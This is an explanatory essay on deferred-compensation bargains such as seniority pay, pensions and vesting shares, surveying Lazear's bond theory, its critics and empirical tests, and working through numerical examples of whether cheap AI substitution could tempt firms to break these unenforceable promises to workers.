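# Will AI substitution unravel deferred-compensation bargains between firms and workers?

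## What is a deferred-compensation bargain?

Deferred compensation is pay that a worker earns now but receives later. Pensions are the best-known kind. Wages that rise with years of service work in much the same way, as do company shares that employees must wait several years to own and partnerships that come after a decade of long hours. Early in their careers, workers accept less than the value of what they produce because they expect to be paid more than that value later.

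Courts will enforce only part of a deferred-compensation bargain. They will order a firm to pay wages for work already done, or a pension already earned, but will not normally order it to keep a worker on for another fifteen years so that the worker can reach the better-paid part of the career. Economists call an understanding between firm and worker that no court will enforce an implicit contract. It is a relational contract if both sides keep to it because they value the future relationship more than the gain from breaking it. An AI system that can do an employee's work cheaply may make that relationship worth less to the firm, which would make the unenforceable part of the bargain less secure.

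### How a firm falls behind on pay

The benchmark for pay in these bargains is the worker's marginal product, which is what his or her labour adds to the firm's revenue, given the other ways the work could be done. The labour economist Lazear (1983), in *Pensions as Severance Pay*, drew the typical pattern as two lines over a career, with pay starting below marginal product and later rising above it.

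Suppose a worker adds $80,000 a year to revenue for forty years. The firm pays $70,000 a year for the first twenty years and $90,000 a year for the last twenty. Ignoring interest, lifetime pay equals lifetime product. After twenty years, though, the firm has paid $200,000 less than the worker has produced. The deferred balance is this cumulative shortfall of pay below marginal product, which the worker expects the firm to repay. It falls to $100,000 after thirty years and reaches zero at retirement. The balance is largest in mid-career, when pay catches up with product, so a worker of 45 or 50 can have more at risk than a colleague of 63.

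Interest complicates the sums without changing the idea. In Lazear (1990), in *Adjusting to an Aging Labor Force*, careers run from age 0 to age 1, w(a) is pay at age a, q(a) is product and r is the interest rate. Competition for workers makes the two streams equal in present value:

∫₀¹ w(a) e^(−ra) da = ∫₀¹ q(a) e^(−ra) da

The deferred balance at age a is then everything produced so far minus everything paid so far, with interest:

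B(a) = ∫₀ᵃ [q(s) − w(s)] e^(r(a−s)) ds

Lazear compared workers in this position to lenders, in effect "holding their firm's bonds". The money flows as it would on a bond, but a bondholder can sue for repayment. The firm may also have no fund set aside to keep its promise. In Lazear's model, a firm with the same number of workers at every age pays more in wages each year than those workers produce. It can cover the difference if it invested what it held back from them when they were young. If it paid that money out as dividends instead, it may have trouble meeting the payroll.

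Pay that rises with age does not prove that a firm is deferring compensation. Pay may also rise because people get better at their jobs, and one well-known theory of training implies the opposite of deferral, with firms paying young workers more than they produce and older workers less. Lazear preferred the deferred-pay account because he thought only it could explain why mandatory retirement was once so common. In his account, a firm that pays older staff more than they produce needs a date on which to stop. Payslips don't show how much pay has been deferred, and estimates of the amount depend on how researchers measure marginal product.

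### What the firm owes and what the worker only expects

With seniority wages, the firm owes a worker the wage for hours already worked, but the higher wage at 55 is only an expectation. Most private employment in the United States is "at will", meaning that either side can end it without giving a reason, and a worker who loses the job also loses the later wage. A union contract can make the pay scale binding while the contract lasts and set the order of layoffs, but it rarely guarantees that the job will exist.

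Defined-benefit pensions, which are set by a formula usually based on salary and years of service, have more legal protection. Once a promised benefit vests, it becomes the worker's legal property. But as Lazear pointed out, vesting secures only the benefits accrued so far, and these can be small until the last few years before retirement. One reason is that many formulas use final salary, so a person who leaves at 30 has a pension tied to a 30-year-old's pay. Some formulas also give more credit for later years of service than for earlier ones. And a vested worker who leaves before the plan's early-retirement age is promised a pension only from the normal retirement age, while colleagues who stay can often retire early on terms that are worth more.

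An employer can also change the plan itself. A pension freeze stops workers from earning new benefits but preserves those already earned. A pension termination ends the plan, and the employer pays out its assets or transfers them to an insurer. If the plan held more than it needed, the employer may recover the surplus in a pension reversion. All three can be lawful and still leave workers with less than they expected. Defined-contribution plans such as the 401(k) carry much less of this risk because the money goes into an account in the worker's name, though the employer's contributions may take some years to vest.

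Unvested shares come with a written contract, but an employee can still lose them by being laid off. If a grant of 4,000 shares vests in equal batches at the end of each year for four years, an employee laid off after eighteen months keeps 1,000 shares and, under the usual terms, forfeits the other 3,000, including any credit for the last six months of work. The firm must deliver each batch to anyone still employed on the vesting date, but it hasn't promised to keep the employee until then. Some agreements reduce this risk, for example by vesting shares early if a new owner dismisses the employee after a takeover. Deferred cash bonuses carry the same risk, and if the firm has discretion over the amount, even an employee who stays may have little to sue for.

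Promotion and partnership are the least protected forms of deferred compensation. A junior lawyer may bring in far more than he or she earns for eight or ten years, hoping to become a partner and share the profits. But the firm owes only the salary of the current grade. It seldom puts a right to promotion in writing, and no fraction of a partnership accrues along the way, so someone who leaves in year seven has gained experience but no share of the partnership. Workers have similarly little protection at companies that customarily promote people after a certain number of years, even if the custom is very reliable.

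### A worked pension example

The expected part is easiest to quantify in a pension. For example, a plan might pay 1.5% of final salary for each year of service, starting at age 65. A worker who joins at 25 and leaves at 50 on a salary of $80,000 has earned a pension of 1.5% × 25 × $80,000, or $30,000 a year.

Had he stayed until 65 and reached a final salary of $120,000, his pension would have been 1.5% × 40 × $120,000, or $72,000 a year. That is $42,000 more than he was owed when he left, but most of the difference was for work he had not yet done. A fairer measure of what leaving cost him uses the share of the full pension that matches his service. He worked 25 of the 40 years, and 25/40 of $72,000 is $45,000. He was owed only $30,000, so he lost $15,000 a year that he had expected but was not yet owed.

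| Part of the $72,000 pension | Where it comes from | Status at age 50 |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 25 years served, at the current salary of $80,000 | Owed |
| $15,000 | The same 25 years, on $40,000 of later raises | Expected |
| $27,000 | 15 further years, at the final salary of $120,000 | Not yet worked for |

The $15,000 a year arises because each raise increases the pension for every year already served as well as for the current one. Over twenty years of retirement, it adds up to $300,000 before discounting. For a salary to rise from $80,000 to $120,000 in fifteen years, it has to grow by only about 2.7% a year, which inflation alone could account for. If it did, the $30,000 pension of a worker who left at 50 would buy, when he reached 65, only what $20,000 bought when he left.

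It is harder to tell whether he has already paid for the missing $15,000. If he took lower wages in his thirties because he was counting on the final-salary formula, the sum is part of his deferred balance. But if his wage plus the pension he accrued each year already matched what he produced that year, he has lost something he hoped for but had not paid for. Much of the argument over broken pension promises depends on which description is right.

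### How much deferred pay is left

Few private-sector workers in the United States now have a pension of this type. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Employee Benefits in the United States* (2026) that 14% of them had access to a defined-benefit plan in March 2026 and 9% participated in one. In state and local government, 86% of workers had access and 75% participated. The remaining private plans are mostly at large workplaces. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that in March 2025 about 36% of workers at sites with 500 or more employees had access, compared with 5% at sites with fewer than 50.

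This decline is decades old, and pension freezes account for part of it. The share of private-sector workers with access to a defined-benefit plan fell from 20% in 2010 to 14% in 2025, which the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Retirement Benefits in the Private Sector* describes as the continuation of a 50-year shift. In figures that Lazear collected, the defined-benefit share of all pension participants dropped from 74% in 1975 to 56% in 1984. The number of people in defined-benefit plans still grew over that period, from 33 million to about 41 million, but newer kinds of plan grew much faster.

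Share-based pay is harder to count. Companies do not have to report their grants to any central body (Rosen, *Equity Compensation*, 2012), so every total is an estimate. Blasi and Kruse's *Employee Ownership and ESOPs* (2025) used a 2022 national survey and found that about 8% of employees held stock options. It also estimates that about 14 million employees are in plans that grant restricted stock or options, or that let staff buy shares. *Employee Ownership by the Numbers* (National Center for Employee Ownership, 2026) cites a lower figure of 11.8 million from the same researchers. Both figures include purchase plans, in which employees typically buy shares out of their own wages, and neither separates unvested shares from those that employees already own, so the amount that workers could forfeit is unknown.

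Companies also give these grants to employees well below executive level. NCEO reports that 92% of public companies that answered a 2024 industry survey gave some form of equity to staff below senior executive level, and 63% offered it to hourly or other overtime-eligible workers. Separately, about 11 million current employees belong to employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs), retirement plans that hold company shares. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the main federal law on private pensions, regulates ESOPs and generally requires them to include all employees. Blasi and Kruse point out that ordinary option and restricted-stock plans do not have to meet those standards.

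No survey measures seniority pay or the prospect of promotion directly. Long tenure is a rough proxy because a worker needs years with one employer to build up a large deferred balance. The median American employee had been in the same job for 4.1 years in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure in 2026* (2026). But among those aged 25 and over, 31.1% of men and 29.0% of women had been with their employer for at least ten years, and at ages 60 to 64 the share was 52.6%.

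Those totals have changed less than talk of the end of the career job suggests. In 1983, the share of workers with ten years or more at their employer was 38% for men and 25% for women, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employees with 10 years or more of tenure with the same employer* (2004). The Employee Benefit Research Institute (EBRI) finds that falling tenure among men and rising tenure among women have roughly offset each other. The workforce has also aged, which raises average tenure. The change is clearer within a single age group. Among men aged 40 to 44, 51.1% had ten years with their employer in 1983 and only 32.5% did in January 2024, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Haven't Worked Same Place 10 Years?* (2024). At about that age, a deferred balance would be near its peak.

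Much of the back-loaded pay in the American private sector disappeared before generative AI arrived, so AI cannot have caused that loss. What remains is concentrated in large firms, in government, among older workers and in share plans. In Japan, the usual contrast, large companies have traditionally hired people straight from education, raised their pay with age and service, and kept them until a fixed retirement age, so more of a worker's career earnings depends on the employer keeping its promises.

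### What cheap AI could change

AI substitution means using an AI system to do work that an employee was paid to do. It differs from AI exposure, which measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI can perform or speed up. An occupation can be highly exposed even if no firm has replaced any of its workers with AI.

When substitution leads a firm to dismiss a worker, whether the dismissal is an efficient separation is a separate question from whether it is a breach. A separation is efficient if it raises total output or welfare, whoever gains from it. A breach occurs when the firm ends or changes the relationship without paying the deferred balance. Lazear showed why firms will sometimes dismiss people inefficiently. A firm acting on short-run profit dismisses a worker whenever the wage exceeds the worker's value to the firm, but the separation is efficient only if the worker is worth more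 elsewhere.

In the earlier example, the worker thirty years into the job earns $90,000, produces $80,000, and has $100,000 still to come. Suppose he could produce and earn $60,000 elsewhere. Even without AI, the firm would save $10,000 a year by dismissing him. If AI lowers his marginal product to $70,000, the firm would save $20,000 a year, but dismissing him would be inefficient because he still produces more there than he would elsewhere. It would also breach the bargain. If AI lowers his marginal product to $20,000, dismissing him would be efficient because he would produce more elsewhere, but it would still breach the bargain unless the firm paid him the $100,000.

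The central question is whether cheap AI gives firms enough reason to break the expected part of these bargains, despite whatever has made them keep it so far. The answer matters both to people in mid-career and to those who have not yet started work. A recruit who foresees a breach has no reason to accept low pay now for high pay later. Recruits will instead ask for full pay from the start or go to an employer who offers it, and the bargain could unravel before most firms had broken any promise.

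## Why do firms and workers agree to later pay?

Economists' best-known explanation for later pay is that it encourages effort. When an employer can't easily see how hard people are working, pay that they would lose on dismissal gives them a reason to do the job properly. Without some such benefit, neither side has an obvious reason to want the arrangement. A worker who accepts less than he produces for twenty years takes a risk he could avoid by finding an employer who pays the full value of his work each year, and competition for workers obliges the firm to return the withheld pay later with interest.

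### Pay as a bond

The idea goes back to Gary Becker and George Stigler, who proposed in 1974 that law enforcers post a bond to keep them honest. *Incentive Contracts* (Lazear 1986) gives the example of a politician who deposits a large sum on taking office and forfeits it if he is caught misbehaving. The checks can be infrequent because the penalty is large.

Few recruits could hand their employer a large deposit on the first day. In papers of 1979 and 1981, Lazear showed that deferred pay can serve much the same purpose. A worker caught shirking (deliberately putting in too little effort) loses the job and any deferred pay still to come. Lazear was particularly interested in the last years of a career, when dismissal is otherwise a weak threat because the worker is about to retire.

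Neumark and Stock (1999), in *Age Discrimination Laws and Labor Market Efficiency*, write the condition for effort as a comparison between working and shirking in a given year. Pay is w, the cost of effort to the worker is e, and the value of the leisure he gives up by having the job is s. The chance that the firm detects shirking and fires him is q. R is his surplus from keeping the job, which means the present value of all his future pay there, pension included, minus the effort and leisure it will cost him. He works if

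w − e − s + R ≥ w − s + (1 − q)R

On the left, he bears the cost of effort and keeps R for certain. On the right, he saves himself the effort but keeps R only with probability 1 − q. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

qR ≥ e

Suppose that proper effort costs the worker the equivalent of $10,000 a year and that a shirker has a 10% chance of losing the job. R, the amount he would lose if fired, must then be at least $100,000. If the firm checked more carefully and raised the chance to 50%, $20,000 would be enough, but at 1% R would have to be $1 million. Monitoring and deferred pay are therefore substitutes, and anything that makes effort easier to observe, including software, reduces how much pay a firm needs to defer.

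### A forty-year career

Suppose a worker produces $100,000 a year for forty years and interest is zero. The firm pays him $80,000 a year for the first twenty years and $120,000 a year for the last twenty, so his lifetime pay and lifetime product are both $4 million. His deferred balance grows by $20,000 a year to a peak of $400,000 in year 20, then falls to zero by year 40. If he could earn $100,000 a year for similar work elsewhere, this balance equals what he would lose if dismissed, which is the R in the no-shirk condition.

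To meet the condition, he must have at least $100,000 to lose, and he does from the end of year 5 to the end of year 35. In the first five and last five years he has less to lose, so he would gain by shirking.

A pension can give a worker more to lose in his last five years. If the firm pays him $115,000 a year instead of $120,000 in the second half of his career, it saves $100,000. It can pay him that amount as a lump sum when he retires, provided it hasn't fired him first. He then has at least $100,000 at stake until his last day. This is why Lazear combined rising pay with a pension that depends on good conduct.

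Shirking in the first five years is harder to prevent. *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* (Akerlof and Katz, 1989) describes the deferred balance as a trust fund that the firm holds for the worker, which starts at zero. Deferring more pay fills the fund faster, but even if the firm paid the worker nothing at first, he would need a year to accumulate $100,000, and until then he would have little reason to work hard. Deferred pay alone can't prevent early shirking if the whole package is worth no more than he could earn elsewhere.

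In their basic model, the cheapest remedy is to pay more than the market rate over the whole career. The premium is the gain from shirking divided by the chance of detection, which here is $100,000 again. The firm could keep the $80,000 and $120,000 wages and add a $100,000 pension. It would then pay $4.1 million for forty years of real work, or $102,500 a year. If it offered only $4 million and the worker produced nothing in his first five years, each year of real work would cost it about $114,000.

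Akerlof and Katz allow for several exceptions. Recruits have something to lose from the start if being fired carries a stigma or moving to another job is expensive. Early shirking also matters less if recruits produce little at first, unless they learn only by working. And a firm can start recruits in jobs where their work is easy to check, then give them more responsibility once their trust funds have grown. If none of these exceptions applies, the firm has to offer jobs that are better than the alternatives, and more people will want those jobs than can get them.

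### Why the bargain needs an end date

By the end of year 40, the firm in the example has repaid everything it held back, but the worker still earns $20,000 a year more than he produces and may well want to keep working. In Lazear's theory, he should retire when the value of what he produces falls to the value of the effort he puts in and the leisure he gives up. A worker who would happily agree to that date at 25 may object to it at 65. Lazear therefore argued that laws against mandatory retirement would make such contracts harder to write.

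High late-career pay also keeps people in jobs they ought to leave before retirement. Suppose that after 35 years another firm offers the worker $110,000 a year. He would produce more there, but he turns it down because he earns $120,000 a year where he is. Lazear (1982), in *Severance Pay, Pensions, and Efficient Mobility*, showed that severance pay can solve this by getting workers to leave only when they are worth more elsewhere. In this example, the firm still owes the worker $100,000 under the bargain. If it offers him that sum to leave now, he would get $650,000 over five years, including $550,000 in wages from the other firm, compared with $600,000 if he stayed. If the outside offer were only $90,000 a year, leaving would bring him $550,000 in all, so he would stay.

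Pensions can do the same thing without the name. The firm designs the plan so that the pension loses value for each year that the worker puts off retiring, and the loss equals the amount by which his wage exceeds his product that year. With P for the present value of the pension, W for the wage and V for marginal product, the rule is

Pₜ − Pₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − Vₜ

A worker who stays another year earns W in wages but loses W − V in pension, so his true pay for that year is V.

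To see whether real pensions worked like this, Lazear coded the rules of 244 large American plans from 1975, covering about 8 million workers, and applied each plan to twelve imaginary employees with different salaries and lengths of service. Except in defined-contribution plans, most pensions lost value when the employee retired later. He calculated from the size of the loss that workers were earning 30–35% more than their marginal product by the time they retired. Lazear later repeated the exercise with 1980 plans and again found that most paid more for early retirement.

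The falling pension values suggest that a pension isn't just a savings account, because nobody withdraws anything before retiring. The 30–35% estimate is less certain, because Lazear didn't observe anyone's output and inferred the overpayment by assuming that firms had set their pension formulas efficiently. He also used an interest rate of 10%, which favours a pension that starts early. Legal changes have also weakened the threat, since a firm normally can't take a vested pension away from someone it fires for slacking. Lazear expected firms to respond by making wages rise more steeply, or by tying pensions more closely to final salary so that smaller raises for poor performers would also shrink their pensions.

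### What it costs to hold a bond

Lang (1987), in *Why Was There Mandatory Retirement?*, argued that holding back large amounts of pay must be costly, contrary to what we have assumed so far. His evidence was that firms pay supervisors. If holding back pay were free, a firm could do without them by holding back more until even a tiny chance of being caught was enough to deter shirking.

Lang suggested several reasons why workers value a dollar of later pay at less than it costs the firm to promise it. Workers may need money now more than firms do. A manager may mistake an honest worker for a shirker and fire him. The firm may also go bankrupt or keep the money, a danger that grows with the amount it owes.

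The result is that the contract ends too early. Neumark and Stock, who build on Lang's work, use i for the rate at which workers discount future pay and r for the rate that firms use. When i is higher than r, the firm sets retirement at the point where

V = e + s + (i − r)e / [q(1 + r)]

Because of the last term, the worker has to retire while his product is still worth more than his effort and lost leisure, rather than when the two are equal. In the running example, e/q is $100,000. If the firm discounts at 5% and the worker at 8%, the difference between the two at retirement is about $2,900 a year. If he trusts the firm less and discounts at 15%, it is about $9,500. Lang concluded that Lazear's contract could not be fully efficient, though whether a government could improve on it depends on why bonds are costly.

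Lang's argument also implies that, if holding bonds is costly, a firm should defer only as much pay as the no-shirk condition requires. The $400,000 peak in the example is four times that amount. If holding bonds cost nothing, the theory would give no reason to choose one pay schedule over another, so it wouldn't rule out that peak. In Lang's simplest case, where effort and productivity don't change with age, the worker accepts very low pay at the start. He then earns a constant wage, which includes interest on his bond, until he retires and gets the bond back as a pension. A long, steep seniority scale is therefore difficult to explain by effort alone.

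### Other reasons why pay rises with age

The simplest alternative explanation is that pay rises with skill, which economists call human capital. If the skills are useful at any firm, competition raises pay in line with what workers produce, and the firm owes them nothing for past work. If the skills are useful at only one firm, the firm and worker share the cost of training and the later gains, according to Becker's theory. The firm would then pay older workers less than they produce and should want them to stay, so it would have no reason to offer a pension that rewards leaving early.

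Pensions could also be a form of saving or insurance, with the employer as a convenient, tax-favoured provider. Lazear accepted this as a partial explanation. But he thought a plan designed for saving or insurance would probably base benefits on a worker's average career salary, which is a better guide to lifetime income. Many plans instead used final salary, which gives late raises extra weight and so makes more sense as an incentive.

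Back-loaded pay may help a firm attract workers who will stay, which matters when it spends heavily on hiring and training. People who expect to leave within two years are unlikely to apply for a job that pays well only after ten. This sorting would be useful even if the firm could monitor everyone perfectly. Workers may also put in effort because employers are still learning how able they are. Camargo, Lange and Pastorino (2022), in *On the Role of Learning, Human Capital, and Performance Incentives for Wages*, model workers who put in effort partly to prove themselves while their ability is uncertain. Such workers have a reason to work hard early on even if their current employer owes them no deferred pay.

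Finally, employers may underpay junior staff because they have market power, meaning they can pay somewhat less than their rivals without losing many workers. A junior's payslip looks the same under market power as under deferral, but the firm expects to make up the underpayment later only if it is deferring pay.

Rubens and Silveira (2026), in *Monopsony and Backloaded Compensation*, tried to separate the two in American accounting firms, using surveys of around 500 firms a year from 2015 to 2024. Accounting firms bill clients for staff at each level, so researchers can compare the revenue from each level with its pay. In the raw figures, staff in their first two years received 30% of what clients paid for their time, and equity partners (those who own part of the firm) received 138%. Partners also win clients and train juniors, so these ratios don't measure marginal product. Rubens and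 Silveira therefore estimated how work at each level affects billings at the others.

Rubens and Silveira found that staff earned 38% less than their marginal product at entry level and began to earn substantially more than it after about fifteen years. In their model, market power alone would hold down junior pay but leave senior staff earning exactly what they produce, so the late overpayment is a sign of deferral. Over a whole career, expected pay was still worth 15% less than expected product. They attribute 42% of the entry-level shortfall to market power and 58% to deferral. A recruit who adds $100,000 to revenue would earn $62,000, with about $22,000 of the gap deferred and about $16,000 lost to the employer's market power.

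Only about 7% of recruits become equity partners and collect the deferred part of their pay in full, so most juniors have earned a small chance of a large reward. They seem to understand this, since a 1% rise in current pay attracts only 0.4% more workers, while a 1% rise in the expected value of the whole career attracts 5.4% more. These estimates are limited because the data are averages for groups of firms and leave out the four largest, and because some of an equity partner's income is a return on ownership.

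### Tests of pay against productivity

Most earlier researchers had no billing records, so they needed another measure of what workers produce. Medoff and Abraham (1980), in *Experience, Performance, and Earnings*, used supervisors' ratings of managers and professionals at two large American companies. Within each grade, more experienced people earned more but did not get better ratings, and in some cases got worse ones. They concluded that a substantial part of the extra pay had some cause other than training. Their follow-up work, which also tracked people over time, supported the same conclusion.

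This depends on whether ratings capture productivity. Comparing people within a grade also has a drawback, because the best performers get promoted out of it while weaker colleagues stay and accumulate experience. According to Holzer, other economists using different data found that experience had a more positive effect on performance.

In *Incentives, Productivity, and Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Moore (1984) compared employees with the self-employed, who have no employer to cheat and whose earnings should therefore follow their productivity. The earnings of the self-employed rose less steeply with age than those of employees, which fits the theory. But self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, and their incomes include a return on the money they put into their businesses.

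Kotlikoff (1988), in *Estimating the Age-Productivity Profile Using Lifetime Earnings*, had the earnings histories of more than 300,000 employees of one large sales company from 1969 to 1983. He assumed that the firm expects to break even on everyone it hires, whatever their age. If so, the difference between what it will pay a recruit of 40 over his remaining career and what it will pay a recruit of 41 contains information about what a 40-year-old produces. These are his estimates for men who joined at 35, in 1980 dollars:

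| Group | Pay at 35 | Product at 35 | Pay at 57 | Product at 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | $18,027 | $39,033 | $48,668 | $19,297 |
| Office workers | $23,290 | $33,020 | $46,052 | $29,062 |
| Salesmen | $33,218 | $33,721 | $33,026 | $27,925 |

The differences between the groups are the most persuasive evidence. Salesmen worked largely on commission, so the firm had little need to defer their pay, which stayed close to the value of their output for most of their careers. Managers' work is the hardest to measure, and they had the widest gap between pay and output. The exact figures are less reliable. Kotlikoff estimated that managers' output was negative after age 62, and he warned of several possible biases. He also assumed that lifetime pay equals the value of lifetime output, so he could not have detected the kind of market power that Rubens and Silveira found.

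Other evidence is less favourable. Kotlikoff himself cites work by Shulamit Kahn and Kevin Lang, who reasoned that workers earning more than they produce should want longer hours than their employers allow. Their survey data suggested that older workers were producing more than they earned. Rubens and Silveira reviewed studies that used company data to estimate how much workers of different ages add to output, and found no conclusive support for deferral. The closest was a 2007 American study in which pay rose faster with age than productivity did, but it did not show that older workers earned more than they produced. Neumark and Stock, however, count a 1999 study from the same group as consistent with Lazear's theory.

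Two further tests looked at the institutions that should accompany deferred pay. Hutchens (1987), in *A Test of Lazear's Theory of Delayed Payment Contracts*, reasoned that firms should have little reason to defer pay for repetitive work because it is easy to monitor. He matched a national survey of workers to official descriptions of their occupations and tested whether repetitive jobs were less likely to have pensions, mandatory retirement, long tenure and high wages for older staff. Economists generally count his results as support for Lazear. But repetitive jobs also tend to offer less to learn, so human-capital theory would predict some of the same pattern.

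*Test of Lazear's Mandatory Retirement Model* (Stern and Todd, 2000) used survey interviews conducted between 1966 and 1983 with 5,020 men who were aged 45 to 59 in 1966. Pensions and mandatory retirement usually went together, as Lazear's theory implies. But men who faced mandatory retirement were also more likely to retire early, even well before the compulsory age. This counts against the theory, which holds that such men earn more than they produce and so should be no more eager than others to retire. Stern and Todd concluded that Lazear's model did not fully explain mandatory retirement.

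### How much of the rise is deferred pay?

No study estimates how much of pay growth across the whole workforce is deferred pay, but Lazear's pension estimates allow a rough calculation. He estimated that employees with thirty years' service and a salary-based pension were paid about 30% more than they produced in their final year. If such an employee's pay had risen from $60,000 to $120,000, they would be producing about $92,000 a year at the end. The other $28,000, nearly half of the $60,000 rise, would be deferred pay. The share would be larger if the employee had also started out earning less than they produced, and smaller if Lazear's 10% interest rate exaggerated the overpayment. The weak results from company data are another reason for caution.

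A reasonable guess is that deferred pay accounts for a third to a half of the raises of managers and professionals who spend decades at a large firm. The share is probably close to zero for salespeople on commission and for people whose work is easy to check. Most workers fall somewhere in between, and higher productivity probably accounts for most of their raises.

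## What stops a firm from breaking the bargain, and how does cheap AI change that?

Halfway through the forty-year career in the running example, the firm has held back $400,000 that no court will order it to pay. It could dismiss the worker, hire someone else at the market rate of $100,000 a year and keep the money. Economists usually explain a firm's restraint by arguing that cheating its current workers would make it harder and more expensive to employ people later. Cheap AI could weaken that restraint, because the firm may expect to employ fewer people.

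### When a firm gains by keeping its word

Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser (2023), in *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts*, set out the standard condition for a relational contract, which goes back to a 1988 model by Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall. Each year the firm either performs, meaning that it keeps its promise, or breaches. Its profit this year is πᴾ if it performs and πᴮ if it breaches. Πᴾ and Π⁰ are the profits it can expect in later years after performing or breaching, and δ is the value today of a dollar next year. The firm keeps its promise if

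δ(Πᴾ − Π⁰) ≥ πᴮ − πᴾ

The right-hand side is what the firm gains immediately by breaking the promise, and the left-hand side is what it loses later because workers no longer trust it.

Workers face a similar condition, since they can leave when another employer offers more. Bentley MacLeod and James Malcomson showed in 1989 that the two conditions can be combined into one. The bargain can last if the two sides' combined future gains outweigh their combined temptation to break it, because they can adjust pay to give more of the gains to whoever is more tempted. The bargain is therefore most secure when the joint gains are large, both sides care about the future, and neither would do well without the other.

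AI can affect each part of the firm's condition. A firm that replaces many of its workers has fewer people whose trust is worth keeping, so Πᴾ moves closer to Π⁰. If AI can do work for which distrustful recruits would demand higher pay, Π⁰ rises. The immediate gain from breach may also grow, because a firm that once needed months to replace its experienced staff may now need only weeks.

### The arithmetic for 100 workers

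Suppose a firm has 100 workers spread evenly over the forty-year career. Their deferred balances range from nothing to $400,000 and average $200,000, so the firm owes them $20 million in all. It would avoid paying this if it dismissed everyone and hired replacements at the market rate.

Suppose also that being trusted is worth $15,000 per worker a year, because workers who trust the firm need less supervision, leave less often and accept later pay. Over 20 years, trust is worth 100 × $15,000 × 20, or $30 million. That is more than the $20 million, so the firm pays. If AI cuts the future workforce to 40, trust is worth only $12 million, and the firm gains by breaking the bargain. The break-even workforce is about 67. These numbers are illustrative and ignore interest, and the result depends heavily on the assumed $15,000. Even with all 100 workers still needed, the firm would gain by breaking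 the bargain if trust were worth less than $10,000 per worker a year.

A firm that needs only 40 people doesn't have to cheat all 100. It could keep the 40 with the smallest balances, who are in the first eight or last eight years of their careers, and dismiss the 60 in between. Those 60 have balances averaging $280,000, so the firm would avoid paying $16.8 million, which is still more than the $12 million that trust is worth.

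The 20-year horizon matters too, because in theory a firm has no reason to keep its promise in the last year if both sides know exactly when their relationship will end. Workers who foresee this won't rely on the firm in the year before, and by the same reasoning the bargain collapses from the start. But Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser note that players in experiments often cooperate early in games with a known end, and that theorists can explain this if each player thinks the other might be of a different type. Still, a firm that announced a date for replacing all its staff with AI would probably damage trust more than one whose employees vaguely expected it to need fewer people someday.

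### Managers who keep promises anyway

Firms may keep their word for reasons other than self-interest. Shleifer and Summers (1987), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, found it implausible that people trust managers only because managers have reputations to protect. They noted that travellers tip in restaurants they'll never visit again, and that most people would not steal even if they could get away with it. Their business example was defined-benefit pension plans, most of which raised payments to existing retirees after the inflation of the late 1970s, although no contract required it.

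They argued that shareholders benefit from appointing managers who put promises to workers ahead of profit, and from making those managers hard to remove. Workers won't accept deferred pay from a firm that will break its promise whenever that raises the share price. A family firm may bring up its heirs to feel responsible for the staff. In other firms, a chief executive who has spent twenty or thirty years at the company has relied on colleagues throughout that time and may feel bound to them. Shareholders give up control so that they can make credible promises, even though they may later wish they hadn't.

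Shleifer and Summers thought reputation would no longer make a firm keep its promises after a large, permanent fall in demand, because the firm would have too little future business to justify the cost. A permanent fall in the need for human labour would have a similar effect. In the example with 40 future workers, a self-interested manager would break the promise, while a trustworthy one would pay the $20 million. Workers are protected only while the trustworthy manager stays, and shareholders could gain $8 million by replacing that manager. Even a trustworthy manager may be unable to pay if rivals that use AI have pushed down prices and the firm has set no money aside.

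AI can also replace the managers. Li, Li and Zhang (2026), in *AI v.s. Humans as Managers*, model a firm that hires a worker at a fixed wage and chooses a human or an AI system to supervise him. The human can allow for the worker's circumstances, such as a week when effort is unusually hard. The AI manager uses only public information but can better commit to enforcing the rules. Firms with more to gain from the future relationship find human managers more attractive. The AI manager commits to supervising the worker strictly, which does not replace a human manager's sense of obligation to pay him.

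Workers may also react less strongly when an AI system treats them badly. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 382 people did repeated production tasks under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, yet workers' motivation and sense of fairness did not suffer. If the same were true in long careers, firms would lose less by breaking promises through an automated process. However, people who lose $400,000 may react differently from people who lose a few dollars in an experiment.

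### How much of the saving is a broken promise?

A firm can save money by replacing a worker with AI without taking anything it owes him. Suppose that in year 20, just as the worker's pay rises to $120,000, an AI system becomes able to do his job for $30,000 a year. Dismissing him would save the firm $90,000 a year. Until now his work has been worth $100,000 a year, so $20,000 of the saving is money the firm would have paid him to make up for past underpayment. The other $70,000 is the fall in the market value of the work.

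| Part of the yearly saving | Amount | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment of past underpayment that the firm escapes | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Fall in the market value of the work | $70,000 | $1.4 million |
| Total | $90,000 | $1.8 million |

If the firm pays the worker $400,000 in severance, it has repaid the deferred balance and still saves $1.4 million over 20 years. When AI is this cheap, a firm can profit from it without breaking its promise. It may still break it, because shareholders gain another $400,000 if nobody punishes the firm. If the system instead cost $95,000 a year, the firm would save $25,000 a year by using it, and $20,000 of that would come from breaking the promise. After paying $400,000 in severance, it would be only $100,000 better off over 20 years. Escaping the promise is therefore more likely to be the firm's main motive when replacing the worker with AI is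 otherwise barely worthwhile.

Severance of $400,000 doesn't cover the worker's full loss. If he can earn $60,000 elsewhere, he loses $60,000 a year, or $1.2 million by retirement. The firm owes him the other $800,000 only if the bargain also insured him against a fall in the value of his work.

One branch of economics holds that such bargains often do include insurance. Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser trace the idea to Martin Baily and Costas Azariadis, who argued in the mid-1970s that workers dislike risk more than firms do. A worker will accept lower average pay in return for a wage that stays the same in good times and bad, which makes the firm partly an insurer.

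The worker in the running example has a strong claim to the $400,000, because he produced that much more than he earned. His claim to the $800,000 is weaker, because his promised lifetime pay equals his expected lifetime product, which leaves nothing for an insurance premium. If his pay had been lower, the difference might have been a premium, but it might also have reflected the employer's market power. His claim to the $800,000 would be stronger if the company had told its recruits they would have a job for life.

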